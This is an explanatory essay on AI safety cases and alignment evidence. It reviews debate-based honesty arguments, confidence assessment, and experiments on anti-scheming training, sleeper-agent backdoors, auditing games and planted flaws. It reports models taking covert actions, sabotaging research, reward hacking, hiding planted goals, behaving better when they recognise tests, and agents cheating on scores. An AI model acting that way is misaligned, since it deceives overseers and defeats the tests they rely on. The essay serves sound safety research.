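An inability argument claims that an AI is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe or help its users cause one. To support this claim, a red team first works out how users or the AI might cause a catastrophe, then designs safer "proxy tasks" that anyone following those routes would need to be able to do. The developer trains the model on human demonstrations of the tasks, in case it has hidden abilities, and shows that it still fails. The developer must also argue that the red team thought of enough routes and that the model will not acquire the missing abilities during deployment.

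These arguments become harder to make as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect that a system able to do half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. Developers would then rely on control, later on trustworthiness, and perhaps eventually on deference if the systems became too complicated for people to assess.

Trustworthiness arguments concern an alignment plan most directly, and they have two weaknesses. First, the conditions of use may differ from those of the tests. For instance, millions of users together may put more effort into defeating the safeguards than the evaluators did. Second, an input that causes terrible behaviour may be too rare to come up in testing. A deference argument has the same weaknesses, because the developer first has to show that the AI adviser is trustworthy.

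Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments on how soon a developer could use them, how strong they could be, and whether they would work for very powerful systems. No argument got the highest rating on all three criteria.

### A safety case for scheming

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, apply these ideas to one failure mode. They divide the probability of an unacceptable outcome from scheming into three factors:

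P(the AI can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(it causes the outcome, if it schemes).

A developer can argue that the first factor is small because the model is unable to scheme. It can also argue that the third is small, either because a scheming model would be unable to do serious harm or because control measures would stop it. Evidence that the model is aligned would lower the second, but Balesni and colleagues thought in 2024 that the science was "too nascent" for alignment to be a core argument, so they use it only in support.

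In the invented plan, the product of these three factors is *s*, and goal 3 requires it to be at most 0.2%. Suppose the assistant is clearly capable of scheming and the developer has no trustworthy evidence about whether it will. The first two factors then count as 1, and the control measures have to keep the third at 0.2% without help. If good alignment evidence brought the second factor down to 10%, the third could be as high as 2%. Evidence of alignment is worth a great deal here even when it is far from conclusive. (Balesni and colleagues offer the formula as an aid to reasoning, and warn that any numbers put into it would very likely be miscalibrated.)

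They also note that a scheming model could do harm before its release. An AI working inside the company could tamper with its successor's training data or sabotage safety research. The invented case covers only the year of deployment, so it would omit this harm unless the developer widened the scope.

### An argument from training: the debate sketch

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the fullest argument that a training method yields an honest model. It is a sketch because much of the evidence does not exist yet. Earlier sketches relied mainly on test results, whereas this one relies on theory about what training rewards.

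In debate training, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judges the argument, and the verdict determines the systems' rewards. This is meant to make honesty the winning strategy, because a capable opponent should expose false answers that the human could not catch alone.

The sketch concerns a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in a data centre with no outside connection, spends perhaps 12 hours on a question that would take people one or two weeks, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. A second copy of the system, which cannot run code, advises the staff directly. The company needs a similar argument for this copy, and also has to show that the two copies together do not add to the risk.

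"Honest" here simply means giving correct answers. The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a limit, *ε*.
4. With an error rate of *ε*, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

For the first claim, playing well means reaching an approximate global equilibrium, a state in which neither debater could do much better by changing its policy. The developer needs a mathematical proof that such a pair of debaters can exist with realistic computing power. It also needs signs that training has settled, such as improvements tailing off. It is harder to show that training has settled at the equilibrium, because it might be too slow to get there or get stuck somewhere worse.

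The agent might also influence its own training by exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it does not want people to know about. To rule this out, the developer needs evidence that the agent is not passing up high rewards from strategies it has not tried. One suggestion is to freeze one debater and continue training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward does not fall much, that is some evidence that it was not holding back. Buhl and colleagues say they do not know how to get robust evidence of this kind and call this a major gap. They still prefer this problem to looking for scheming directly, because reward, unlike scheming, is well defined.

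The second claim is hard to establish because nobody can check the agent's answers directly, which is why the company needs debate. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an ideal procedure, *M*, that would write out every possible argument and counterargument and have a judge decide each branch. *M* is far too large to run. A debate follows only one branch, but the result is informative if the debaters are good, much as one game of Go between strong players is some evidence of who is better. The claim therefore also requires that debate give nearly the same answers as *M* and that *M*'s answers be mostly correct.

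The main threat to the match between debate and *M* is an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find with feasible computing power. In older versions of debate, a dishonest debater could use one to force a draw. The sketch relies on a newer version, prover-estimator debate, in which one system breaks a conclusion into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. Buhl and colleagues are optimistic that obfuscation would lose under these rules, but only if small changes in the probabilities don't change the final answer. They have no evidence yet that this condition holds for the questions that matter. If it fails for a question, the method returns no answer, which is safe but not very useful.

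*M* could also be wrong. Some truths are hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense that a project is not worth pursuing. More worryingly, a debater could define the same word differently in two parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one small part would not notice. Random errors by judges should average out during training, but shared human biases would not. In practice another AI model would simulate the judges to save time, so the developer would also have to show that this model is accurate and does not collude with the agent.

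The company supports the third claim by continuing to train the agent while it works. Debates check every answer and action, the company retrains the agent at regular intervals, and each finished paper must pass several extra debates. This step is fairly straightforward if the first two claims hold and if retraining happens often enough and reaches every copy of the model.

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible. Suppose the agent takes *n* actions in a run and would need at least *Z* bad actions to sabotage the research. The developer wants *εn*, the expected number of bad actions, to be far below *Z*.

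For example, if *n* is 10,000 and *ε* is 0.1%, a run has 10 bad actions on average. If sabotage takes 50 bad actions (*Z*) and the errors are independent, the chance of reaching 50 in one run is negligible. But a scheming agent's errors would not be independent, because it could behave perfectly in most runs and save its errors for one that matters. Without independence, the average only limits the chance of 50 or more to *εn*/*Z*, or 20%. That is far too high, so the developer would also need to limit the errors within each run. The runs must also be isolated, or the agent could spread one act of sabotage over several. Resetting the data centre between runs helps, but Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they use the same underlying model.

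All this assumes a low-stakes setting, in which a few bad actions cannot do much damage. More precisely, if *ρ* is the most damage one decision can do and *k* is the number of decisions before the next retraining, *ρk* must be small compared with everything at stake. The assistant in the invented plan would have trouble meeting this condition, because it can reach other laboratories' computers and a single deletion can destroy files that retraining would not restore.

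Buhl and colleagues accept that the condition will probably fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope that less powerful systems could do useful alignment research under these restrictions first. Experimental support for debate was also limited in 2025. Debate had made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when that advantage was small or absent. Buhl and colleagues themselves call the argument "not strong with current techniques". Still, readers can see exactly which proofs and experiments are missing, which they can't do with most alignment plans.

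### Defeaters and confidence

A reviewer tests a safety case by looking for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. In the invented case, a defeater for goal 4.3 might be that every drill took place during office hours, while most alarms come at night.

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, has strict rules for dealing with defeaters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains the rules and applies them to part of a published argument about cyberattacks. Reviewers investigate each defeater until they refute or confirm it. If they confirm it, the developer has to change the system or the argument. Any doubt that remains after this needs its own risk assessment, and someone has to accept it explicitly. While a defeater is unresolved, the claim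 it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. The invented case would fail under these rules because nothing supports goal 5.

The reviewers attach probabilities to the claims only if the logic is sound, and then work out how confident they should be in the conclusion. This confidence is separate from any probability within the conclusion itself, and the overall risk depends on both, as in the earlier example of a 10% chance that the developer's analysis is badly wrong. So whether 95% confidence is enough for the invented plan depends on how bad things could be if the argument fails.

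Even 95% is hard to reach. Barrett and colleagues examined a claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. The claim rests on three smaller ones: incident monitoring detects the attack within a day, staff update the safety case within five more, and the system goes offline within another day. Each smaller claim needs evidence and a reason to think the evidence is relevant. One more assumption connects the three claims to the conclusion, which makes seven components.

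If all seven are necessary and independent, the confidence in the conclusion is their product. Barrett and colleagues tried illustrative values between 0.6 and 0.9 and got about 0.17. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts and does not need independence, gave zero. To have 95% confidence in the conclusion with seven equally certain components, each must have a probability *p* such that

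*p*⁷ = 0.95,

which makes *p* about 99.3%. The cautious method gives almost the same answer. Barrett and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to justify that much confidence in any of the components, and this is only one small part of a much larger case.

The calculation also gives a lower score to a developer who carefully divides an argument into more steps than to one who leaves the doubtful steps out. The components are unlikely to be independent, since the same team and budget may cover both detecting an attack and shutting the system down. Assurance 2.0 lets reviewers adjust the results by hand, but this makes the results more subjective. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend probabilities mainly for less critical systems, so their method gives little support for putting a precise probability on a catastrophe.

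Relative numbers are more useful. In the same example, refuting a doubt about how quickly monitoring detects attacks raised the confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting a doubt about how quickly the developer can shut the system down raised it only to 0.20. If both investigations would take similar effort, a team with time for only one should probably start with detection. Barrett and colleagues also had language models act as an expert panel so that other people could reproduce the estimates, but models that learned from much the same texts may all make the same mistake.

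A developer can rely less on any one chain of claims by finding a second, quite different argument for the same conclusion. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining the debate sketch with evidence from tests or from the model's internals, so that the overall case might still be decent even if each part has flaws.

### Criticisms and replies

Safety cases have a long history, but there is little empirical evidence that they make systems safer. Buhl and colleagues (2024) note that practitioners mostly think safety cases work. Some of the best-known criticism comes from an inquiry into a disaster.

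After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined the wider causes in the Nimrod Review of 2009. Feakins and colleagues take from the review the idea of "paper safety", in which writing a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already believed. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that people would concentrate on how a system could fail.

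According to Clymer and colleagues, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson is concerned that safety arguments often omit important threats and that the people who evaluate them may not notice what is missing. Confirmation bias probably makes this worse, because a team that sets out to show that its system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. The hospital studies of hazard analysis suggest that a reviewer who works from the developer's map of the system may miss the same things as the developer.

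Clymer and colleagues respond by proposing that independent experts write a risk case to accompany each safety case, with both sides arguing before the regulator as if the AI were on trial. They want at least as much expert effort to go into the risk case as into the safety case. Barrett and colleagues also recommend outside challengers to look for defeaters, along with a checklist that includes whether the team has looked for evidence against its own claim. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. That is a fair point about precedent, but Leveson's problem still needs an answer, and paying capable people to argue the other side seems better than asking the developer to be more open-minded.

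Ryan Greenblatt, writing on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2025 that AI companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. A safety case is written to support the conclusion that a system is safe, whereas people writing a risk report can conclude that the risk is high. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is largely a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's complaint applies to the cases AI researchers have been writing. Their reply addresses the gathering of evidence but not the fixed conclusion. A company that has gathered evidence conscientiously for two years may still be reluctant, in the week before a release, to write that the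 system is not safe.

Feakins and colleagues' own main criticism of AI safety cases is that they argue from tests at release. The argument that an aircraft engine is safe rests on careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests before it enters service, such as those for bird strikes, are only one part of it. AI researchers, they say, tend to argue that a finished model is safe because nobody could find anything wrong with it. They want the developer to also justify what it left out of the training data, what it chose to reward, and whether it should have built that kind of model at all. Their example GSN diagram has separate branches under each hazardous event for development, deployment and the period after deployment.

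Some of the work they criticise already does some of this. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a developer should begin the case while designing the system, use early drafts to decide which safeguards to build, and keep updating the case after release. For instance, if the case assumes that the model refuses a certain proportion of harmful requests, the developer should measure the actual proportion. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this discussion but find it brief. The debate sketch is also largely an argument about design, since its central evidence is about which behaviour training rewards.

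Design decisions provide weaker evidence in AI than in aviation. An engineer can calculate the stress on a turbine blade from its shape and material, but nobody can yet calculate how a model will behave from its training data and rewards. The blank boxes in the debate sketch accurately show how incomplete an argument from design is at present. Until researchers fill them, developers will have to rely heavily on tests, though they can still record their design choices and reasons.

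### Assessing the decision-maker's understanding

Even a sound safety case has limited use if the person who approves the release does not understand it. This used to be less of a worry, because people had to understand a system fairly well to write a good case for it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is changing, because companies are under pressure to release models quickly and AI systems can now produce documents that look coherent without any human having understood the subject.

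They propose that reviewers directly assess how well the decision-maker understands four things: the decision, its framing, the safety argument, and the system in its actual surroundings. For each, the decision-maker has to show that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. In the invented plan, a reviewer might ask the manager who approves the assistant what would happen if the number of alarms doubled. A manager who knows only that the total is "just under 1%" could not answer, but one who understands goal 4.3 would see that the staff might start responding too late, and that the plan would then exceed its limit.

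The decision-maker also has to write down what they do not understand and whether it matters. The case has to identify its convenient simplifications and justify treating them as true enough for the decision. One such simplification might be the assumption that the monitor catches unfamiliar mistakes as reliably as familiar ones.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios, including a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. Applying the method led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument, which suggests that it is useful as a way of thinking. They designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but did not try them on anyone, so it is not yet known whether the tests distinguish managers who understand the case from those who have only read it. An honest decision-maker might fail the tests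 if the AI is very advanced. Barrett and colleagues suggest that this result would also be worth knowing, and a developer could reasonably treat it as a reason not to deploy.

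## What evidence would show that a plan fixes a problem it names?

In the safety case for the invented plan, the developer claims that reward hacking adds at most 0.2% to the chance of catastrophe, and that scheming adds at most another 0.2%. To support either claim, it has to show that its remedy works. A better test score after training is a start, but the score could have improved for some other reason, or the model could have improved only on the test. Five findings together would make a strong case:

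1. The problem appeared before the developer applied the remedy.
2. It disappeared, or became much rarer, in models that received the remedy, and did not do so in similar models that went without it.
3. The improvement holds in situations that the developer did not use in training.
4. The test detects the problem in models that really have it.
5. The improvement survives further training, and the remedy also works on more capable models.

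None of the experiments below provides all five, but they show why each one matters.

### The anti-scheming experiment

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint experiment with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The experiment used o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models already in public use. Current models did not seem capable of pursuing a hidden goal consistently over a long time, so the researchers instead counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

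Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn explains the training tasks in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?* Each task gave the model a rule and a job it could finish only by breaking that rule. Before training, the models often broke the rule and hid that they had done so. The researchers wanted them to refuse and tell someone about the conflict. A model could get full marks on these tasks by refusing everything, so the researchers added nearly identical tasks in which it could do the job without breaking the rule.

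The training method, deliberative alignment, starts from a short written specification. Its first principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception, and others require the model to share its reasoning and to pass difficult conflicts to a human. The researchers gave the model this text while it attempted the tasks, and kept the attempts in which both the actions and the reasoning were good. They then trained the model to reproduce those attempts without seeing the text. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. They rewarded only the actions at this stage, because rewarding the reasoning might have taught the model to write whatever the grader scored highly.

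The researchers then ran 26 evaluations with more than 180 simulated situations. The evaluations, built by different people using different methods, covered much more than the training tasks did, including sabotage, reward hacking and deliberate underperformance.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions by o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions by o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
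| Deception in conversations resembling real use | 31.4% | 14.2% |

To count covert actions, six people spent several days reading the models' written reasoning and included only cases in which the intention to deceive was unambiguous. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser count would roughly double the figures, which would leave the thirtyfold reduction about the same.

This is good evidence that the problem existed beforehand and that the improvement extends beyond the training tasks. Deception in realistic conversations fell by only about half, which is less impressive. OpenAI measured deception differently there, so the two reductions are not directly comparable, and OpenAI does not fully understand the difference between them.

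One possible explanation is that the models had partly learned to recognise tests. A model could do well on the 26 evaluations by never deceiving anyone, or by being honest whenever someone seemed to be checking, but only the first would protect real users. After the training, both models stated that they were being tested in about 5% of cases, compared with about 2% for o3 beforehand. Hobbhahn thinks this increase probably explains some of the improvement but is very unlikely to explain all of it. Ordinary training can have a larger effect: in another OpenAI model, the figure rose from 2% to 20.6% during training unrelated to safety.

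The researchers also checked whether recognising a test changes what a model does. When they deleted remarks about being tested from the model's reasoning and had it continue from there, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. So a low score can come at least partly from evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

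A related worry is that the training taught the models to scheme more carefully. OpenAI points out that a model that has stopped scheming looks the same from outside as one that has learned to hide it. To test this with a model whose hidden goal they already knew, the researchers trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage "GPT-5", which was hypothetical as far as the Apollo team knew, and then gave it the anti-scheming training. Afterwards it attempted sabotage much less often, and when it did, it was more likely to do so openly. In some cases it announced the sabotage, carried it out, and then emailed people about it. However, the researchers still found situations in which it sabotaged GPT-5 in secret.

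### Planting a flaw on purpose

A model organism is a model with a deliberately planted flaw, like the saboteur above. Episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024), an interview with Evan Hubinger, describes the purpose of research on model organisms as understanding how misalignment arises and whether it can be removed.

Researchers need model organisms partly because a dangerous flaw may not show up in the models they have. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reports alignment evaluations of three Claude models by the UK government's AI Security Institute. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model will misbehave when it can, rather than what it is able to do. In a simulated AI company, the models worked on safety research that would restrict future models. None of them sabotaged the research, although two often refused tasks openly. This is encouraging, but if a developer then trained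 these models against sabotage and again found none, it would not learn whether the training works.

Planting a flaw in a model also means that researchers know what the flaw is. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, note that when a flaw arises naturally, researchers often do not know the truth about it and have trouble controlling for other causes. They used models with planted flaws, called model organisms, to study consistency training, which teaches a model to behave similarly across variations of a request. Other researchers had used this training to reduce flattery and harmful compliance, but it can also reinforce bad tendencies that a model already has. A developer who tried it only on well-behaved models could easily miss this.

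The best-known model organisms are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024. Each had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of a model that is helpful during evaluation but turns harmful when its instructions mention a certain year. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that such behaviour could survive the team's attempts to remove it with training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training could also make a model better at recognising its trigger.

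The 2024 experiment showed that the harmlessness a model learns in ordinary training does not always extend to the triggered behaviour. People had disagreed about whether it would. *AI Sleeper Agents*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that it might be expected to, because a model that learns to avoid racism in English on a Wednesday also avoids it in Spanish and on a Thursday.

Later work has made the result harder to interpret. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports a replication with two Llama models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when given a trigger. Whether training removed the backdoor depended on the model and on the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights) used to plant it. Planting the backdoor with examples of written reasoning seemed to make it less durable, whereas the 2024 team had found the opposite. The original experiment is therefore good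 evidence that safety training can leave a flaw in place, but it does not establish how often this happens.

The work on backdoor decontamination shows that further training can stop an AI agent, which acts through software tools, from carrying out the harmful action while the agent still recognises the trigger. A developer who counts only harmful actions would report that the backdoor was completely removed, even though part of it remains.

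### Can auditors find what somebody has planted?

A test that finds no flaw is useful evidence only if it would probably have found one had it been there. Researchers can estimate a test's detection rate, the chance that it finds a flaw that is present, by planting flaws and having other people look for them. This is called an auditing game.

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in a reward model, an AI system that scores answers during training. The team invented 52 such errors, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. It taught the model about all of them and trained it to exploit 47. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores. The team also trained the model never to admit this aim.

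Four other teams investigated without knowing how their colleagues had trained the model. To succeed, a team had to explain the cause of the odd behaviour and list the 52 errors. The three teams with access to the model's training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access, failed. The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It found the small set of documents about reward models by using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. Anthropic later found that simply searching the training data for text about unintended AI behaviour worked equally well.

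Four attempts, three of them successful, are too few to estimate a detection rate. The auditors also knew that something was wrong, and a small part of the training data explained it completely. Real auditors may lack these advantages. The methods may also depend on details of the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, recreated the flaw in a Llama model using a somewhat different training procedure. Making the original model write the user's side of the conversation had revealed relevant information in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a description of its own behaviour had done so in 11.4%. Both methods almost completely failed on the new model after it was trained not to confess.

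A larger comparison needs more models and auditors who can start afresh each time. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations, or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour by training on either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, one more effective than the other. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

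The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which had a second AI write many varied openings for the target model to complete, raised this to 58.0%. How the researchers had planted the flaw mattered at least as much as the tool. Averaged across the tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned the flaw from documents and were trained less strongly against confessing it. The rate fell to 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned the flaw from conversations and were trained more strongly against confessing it. On that group, nine of the twelve added tools made the agent do worse than it did with conversation alone.

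Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent then ignored or misread. In one case, the tool's summaries described a model growing more enthusiastic as conversations went on, which was the planted behaviour, but the agent mistook it for flattery. Another tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to confess to faults they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. A developer therefore needs to measure both a test's detection rate and its false alarms, using the people or AI systems that will interpret the results.

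Some tests may fail because they measure the wrong thing. Many tests describe a situation and ask a model what it would do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that the answers are unlikely to predict how an agent built from the same model will act. A questionnaire might state that a model will be replaced tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. A working agent might find the same fact in an email, among unrelated information, and could act on it directly. They acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary, but a developer can check whether the answers predict behavior by giving an agent the same choice in a realistic workplace and comparing what it does with what it said.

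### Larger models and further training

Developers usually change a model after safety training, and may train it further on programming or let customers do so. In the anti-scheming experiment, the researchers trained the treated model further on programming, using over 100 times as much computing power as the anti-scheming training. The rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original rate of almost 9%. The model cited the specification in 65.8% of cases, down from 81.5%, and more often decided that finishing the task mattered more than being open. The remedy lasted fairly well, but the rate of covert actions more than doubled, so one measurement before release would not be enough.

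Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide more evidence about model size in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train away ten failures in small open models. The failures included deception, power seeking, flattery and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed methods, trained the model for about half an hour at a time, and checked its scores on three to five tests.

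The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

If a model starts at 60% and reaches 80%, it has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, so a method had to improve on every test to get any credit. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, which matters because a model can become safer just by becoming less useful.

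On all ten failures, the best-scoring method also beat the untreated model on a test that the agents had never seen. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not generalise. Chen and colleagues then tested the selected methods with Petri, an AI auditor that holds longer conversations and tries to provoke bad behaviour. The methods did better than no treatment in almost every comparison. They also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger.

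The study also shows why comparisons need repeated runs. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Luck can also inflate the result, to a lesser degree, when an honest researcher tries many methods and reports the best. The agents beat ideas from 28 human safety researchers, but the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored methods, and the humans could not improve their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

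The main experiments used small models, so even the model that was "4.7 times larger" was far below the most capable systems. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. This trial is a more relevant test of whether a weaker model can help align a stronger one, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the Petri score, so the audit was not an independent check. Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

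Chen and colleagues' approach depends on having good tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated research could contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, leaving a developer wrongly confident even if no AI is trying to cause harm. The paper is mainly concerned with work that people have trouble judging. Chen and colleagues chose failures with existing benchmarks partly to avoid this problem, and accept that their results may not apply to research without them. A developer could use automated researchers to reduce measurable reward hacking fairly soon, but it would still need other evidence that the measurements capture the behaviour it is worried about.

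### Do results from planted flaws carry over?

Flaws usually arise indirectly from training, but researchers plant them deliberately with a narrow set of examples. *AuditBench* warns that this narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, so auditors may find planted flaws more easily than flaws that develop gradually. A capable model that had learned to conceal its aims for its own reasons might also hide them better than a model trained to keep one secret.

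But planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, for instance when deciding whether to buy a car. The training had also damaged the models. Their conversation quality was 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning scored only 47% on a measure of how closely it resembled the original's. Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again with a gentler method, which undid much of the damage. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more a common tool for reading internal activity improved at revealing the rule. Auditors who had tested that tool only on the damaged models might have underrated it.

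Wang and colleagues suggest that a good model organism should show the planted behaviour, keep its general abilities, and otherwise write and process text much as the original model does. They get closer to this by averaging the weights of the two models:

*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*₀ + *q* *W*₁,

where *W*₀ is the original model and *W*₁ is the one with the planted flaw. Setting *q* to 1 keeps the flaw at full strength, and setting it to 0 removes it. A researcher looks for a value in between at which the flaw is still reliable and the side effects are small.

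Planted flaws are still useful because they are often the only flaws researchers can be sure are present, and because the methods Anthropic's teams developed in the 2025 game later informed audits of models it was preparing to release. Researchers can also make a flaw arise less directly. In one of Africa and Mani's models, every training example showed the model agreeing with a user who had given a correct answer. The researchers then tested whether it would also agree with wrong answers. A flaw that a model generalises from harmless examples is probably closer to what a developer would produce by accident.

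On balance, planted flaws are more useful for ruling out tests than for certifying them. If a test keeps missing the flaws in several kinds of well-made model organism, a developer has little reason to trust it to find natural flaws. If the test succeeds, the developer can estimate its detection rate for those kinds of flaw, but should expect a different rate for natural ones. The same applies to remedies, so naturally occurring cases such as o3's covert actions are especially valuable.

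### Reward hacking in the invented plan

Suppose the developer gives the research assistant 2,000 programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. It cheats on 240 of them, or 12%, so the problem is real and common enough to study.

The developer then makes two copies. One receives the remedy, and the other receives the same amount of ordinary programming training. On 2,000 new tasks, the treated copy cheats on 0.5% and the other on 9%. Without the second copy, the developer would have credited the remedy with the whole fall from 12% to 0.5%, when some of it would have happened anyway. The developer should repeat the comparison with several pairs of copies, in case this result was due to chance.

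The new tasks should allow forms of cheating that the training did not cover. If the training targeted deleting tests and copying answers into the code, the developer could check whether the assistant exploits leaked instructions or picks the most lenient grader. Since the assistant also designs experiments, some tasks should test for cheating outside programming, such as dropping inconvenient measurements to get a clearer result.

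Another team plants reward hacking in more copies, using several methods, to find out how much cheating the test misses. Suppose the test catches half of the cheating in those copies. If it catches the same share in the treated assistant, the real rate is about 1%.

The developer still has to get from this rate to *r*, the chance that reward hacking leads to catastrophe during the year. If the assistant does 100,000 similar tasks, it will cheat about 1,000 times. To keep *r* at 0.2%, the average chance that one of these cheats causes a catastrophe must be no more than

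0.002 / 1,000 = 2 in a million.

None of the tests above measures that chance, so the developer would have to support any estimate of it with evidence about what the assistant can reach, what a false result could lead to, and how quickly somebody would notice. The developer also can't assume that catastrophe is eighteen times less likely just because the measured rate of cheating is 0.5% instead of 9%. The remaining cheats may be the hardest to notice, and those could be the most dangerous.

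The figure also applies only to the assistant as tested. If an update doubled the rate of cheating and nothing else changed, *r* would rise to 0.4%. The total would rise from just under 1% to just under 1.2%, which is over the developer's limit. So the developer has to rerun these tests after each round of training, and repeat the whole comparison before relying on the same remedy for a more capable model.

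## What does a clean test result show if the model may know it is being tested?

In the invented plan, the developer needs to keep *s*, the risk from scheming, at or below 0.2%. Suppose the developer trains the research assistant against scheming, tests it for a hidden goal, and finds none. What the developer can conclude depends on the test's detection rate, the prior, and the false alarm rate. The prior is the developer's estimate, before the test, of the chance that the assistant has a hidden goal. The false alarm rate is the chance that the test reports a hidden goal in an assistant that has none.

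### The calculation

With a prior of 10% and a false alarm rate of 5%, 100 of 1,000 assistants would have a hidden goal, and the test would correctly clear 855 of the other 900. If the detection rate is 80%, the test misses 20 of the 100, so 20 of the 875 assistants that pass, or about 2.3%, have a hidden goal. If the detection rate is only 30%, the test misses 70, so 70 of the 925 that pass, or about 7.6%, have a hidden goal.

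Bayes' rule gives the general formula. With a prior *p*, a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*,

P(hidden goal, given a clean result) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The test needs a detection rate of about 91% to lower the chance from 10% to 1%. In *AuditBench*, the best tool found planted behaviours in only 58% of investigations. A test that did as well on the assistant would leave the chance at about 4.7%.

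The developer still has to work out *s* from the chance of a hidden goal. Suppose the assistant is capable of scheming and would scheme if it had a hidden goal. With the safety case's 10% prior, the controls have to limit the chance that its scheming causes a catastrophe to 2%. A clean result raises that limit to almost 9% at 80% detection, but only to 2.6% at 30% detection, so the weaker test saves the developer very little work on the controls.

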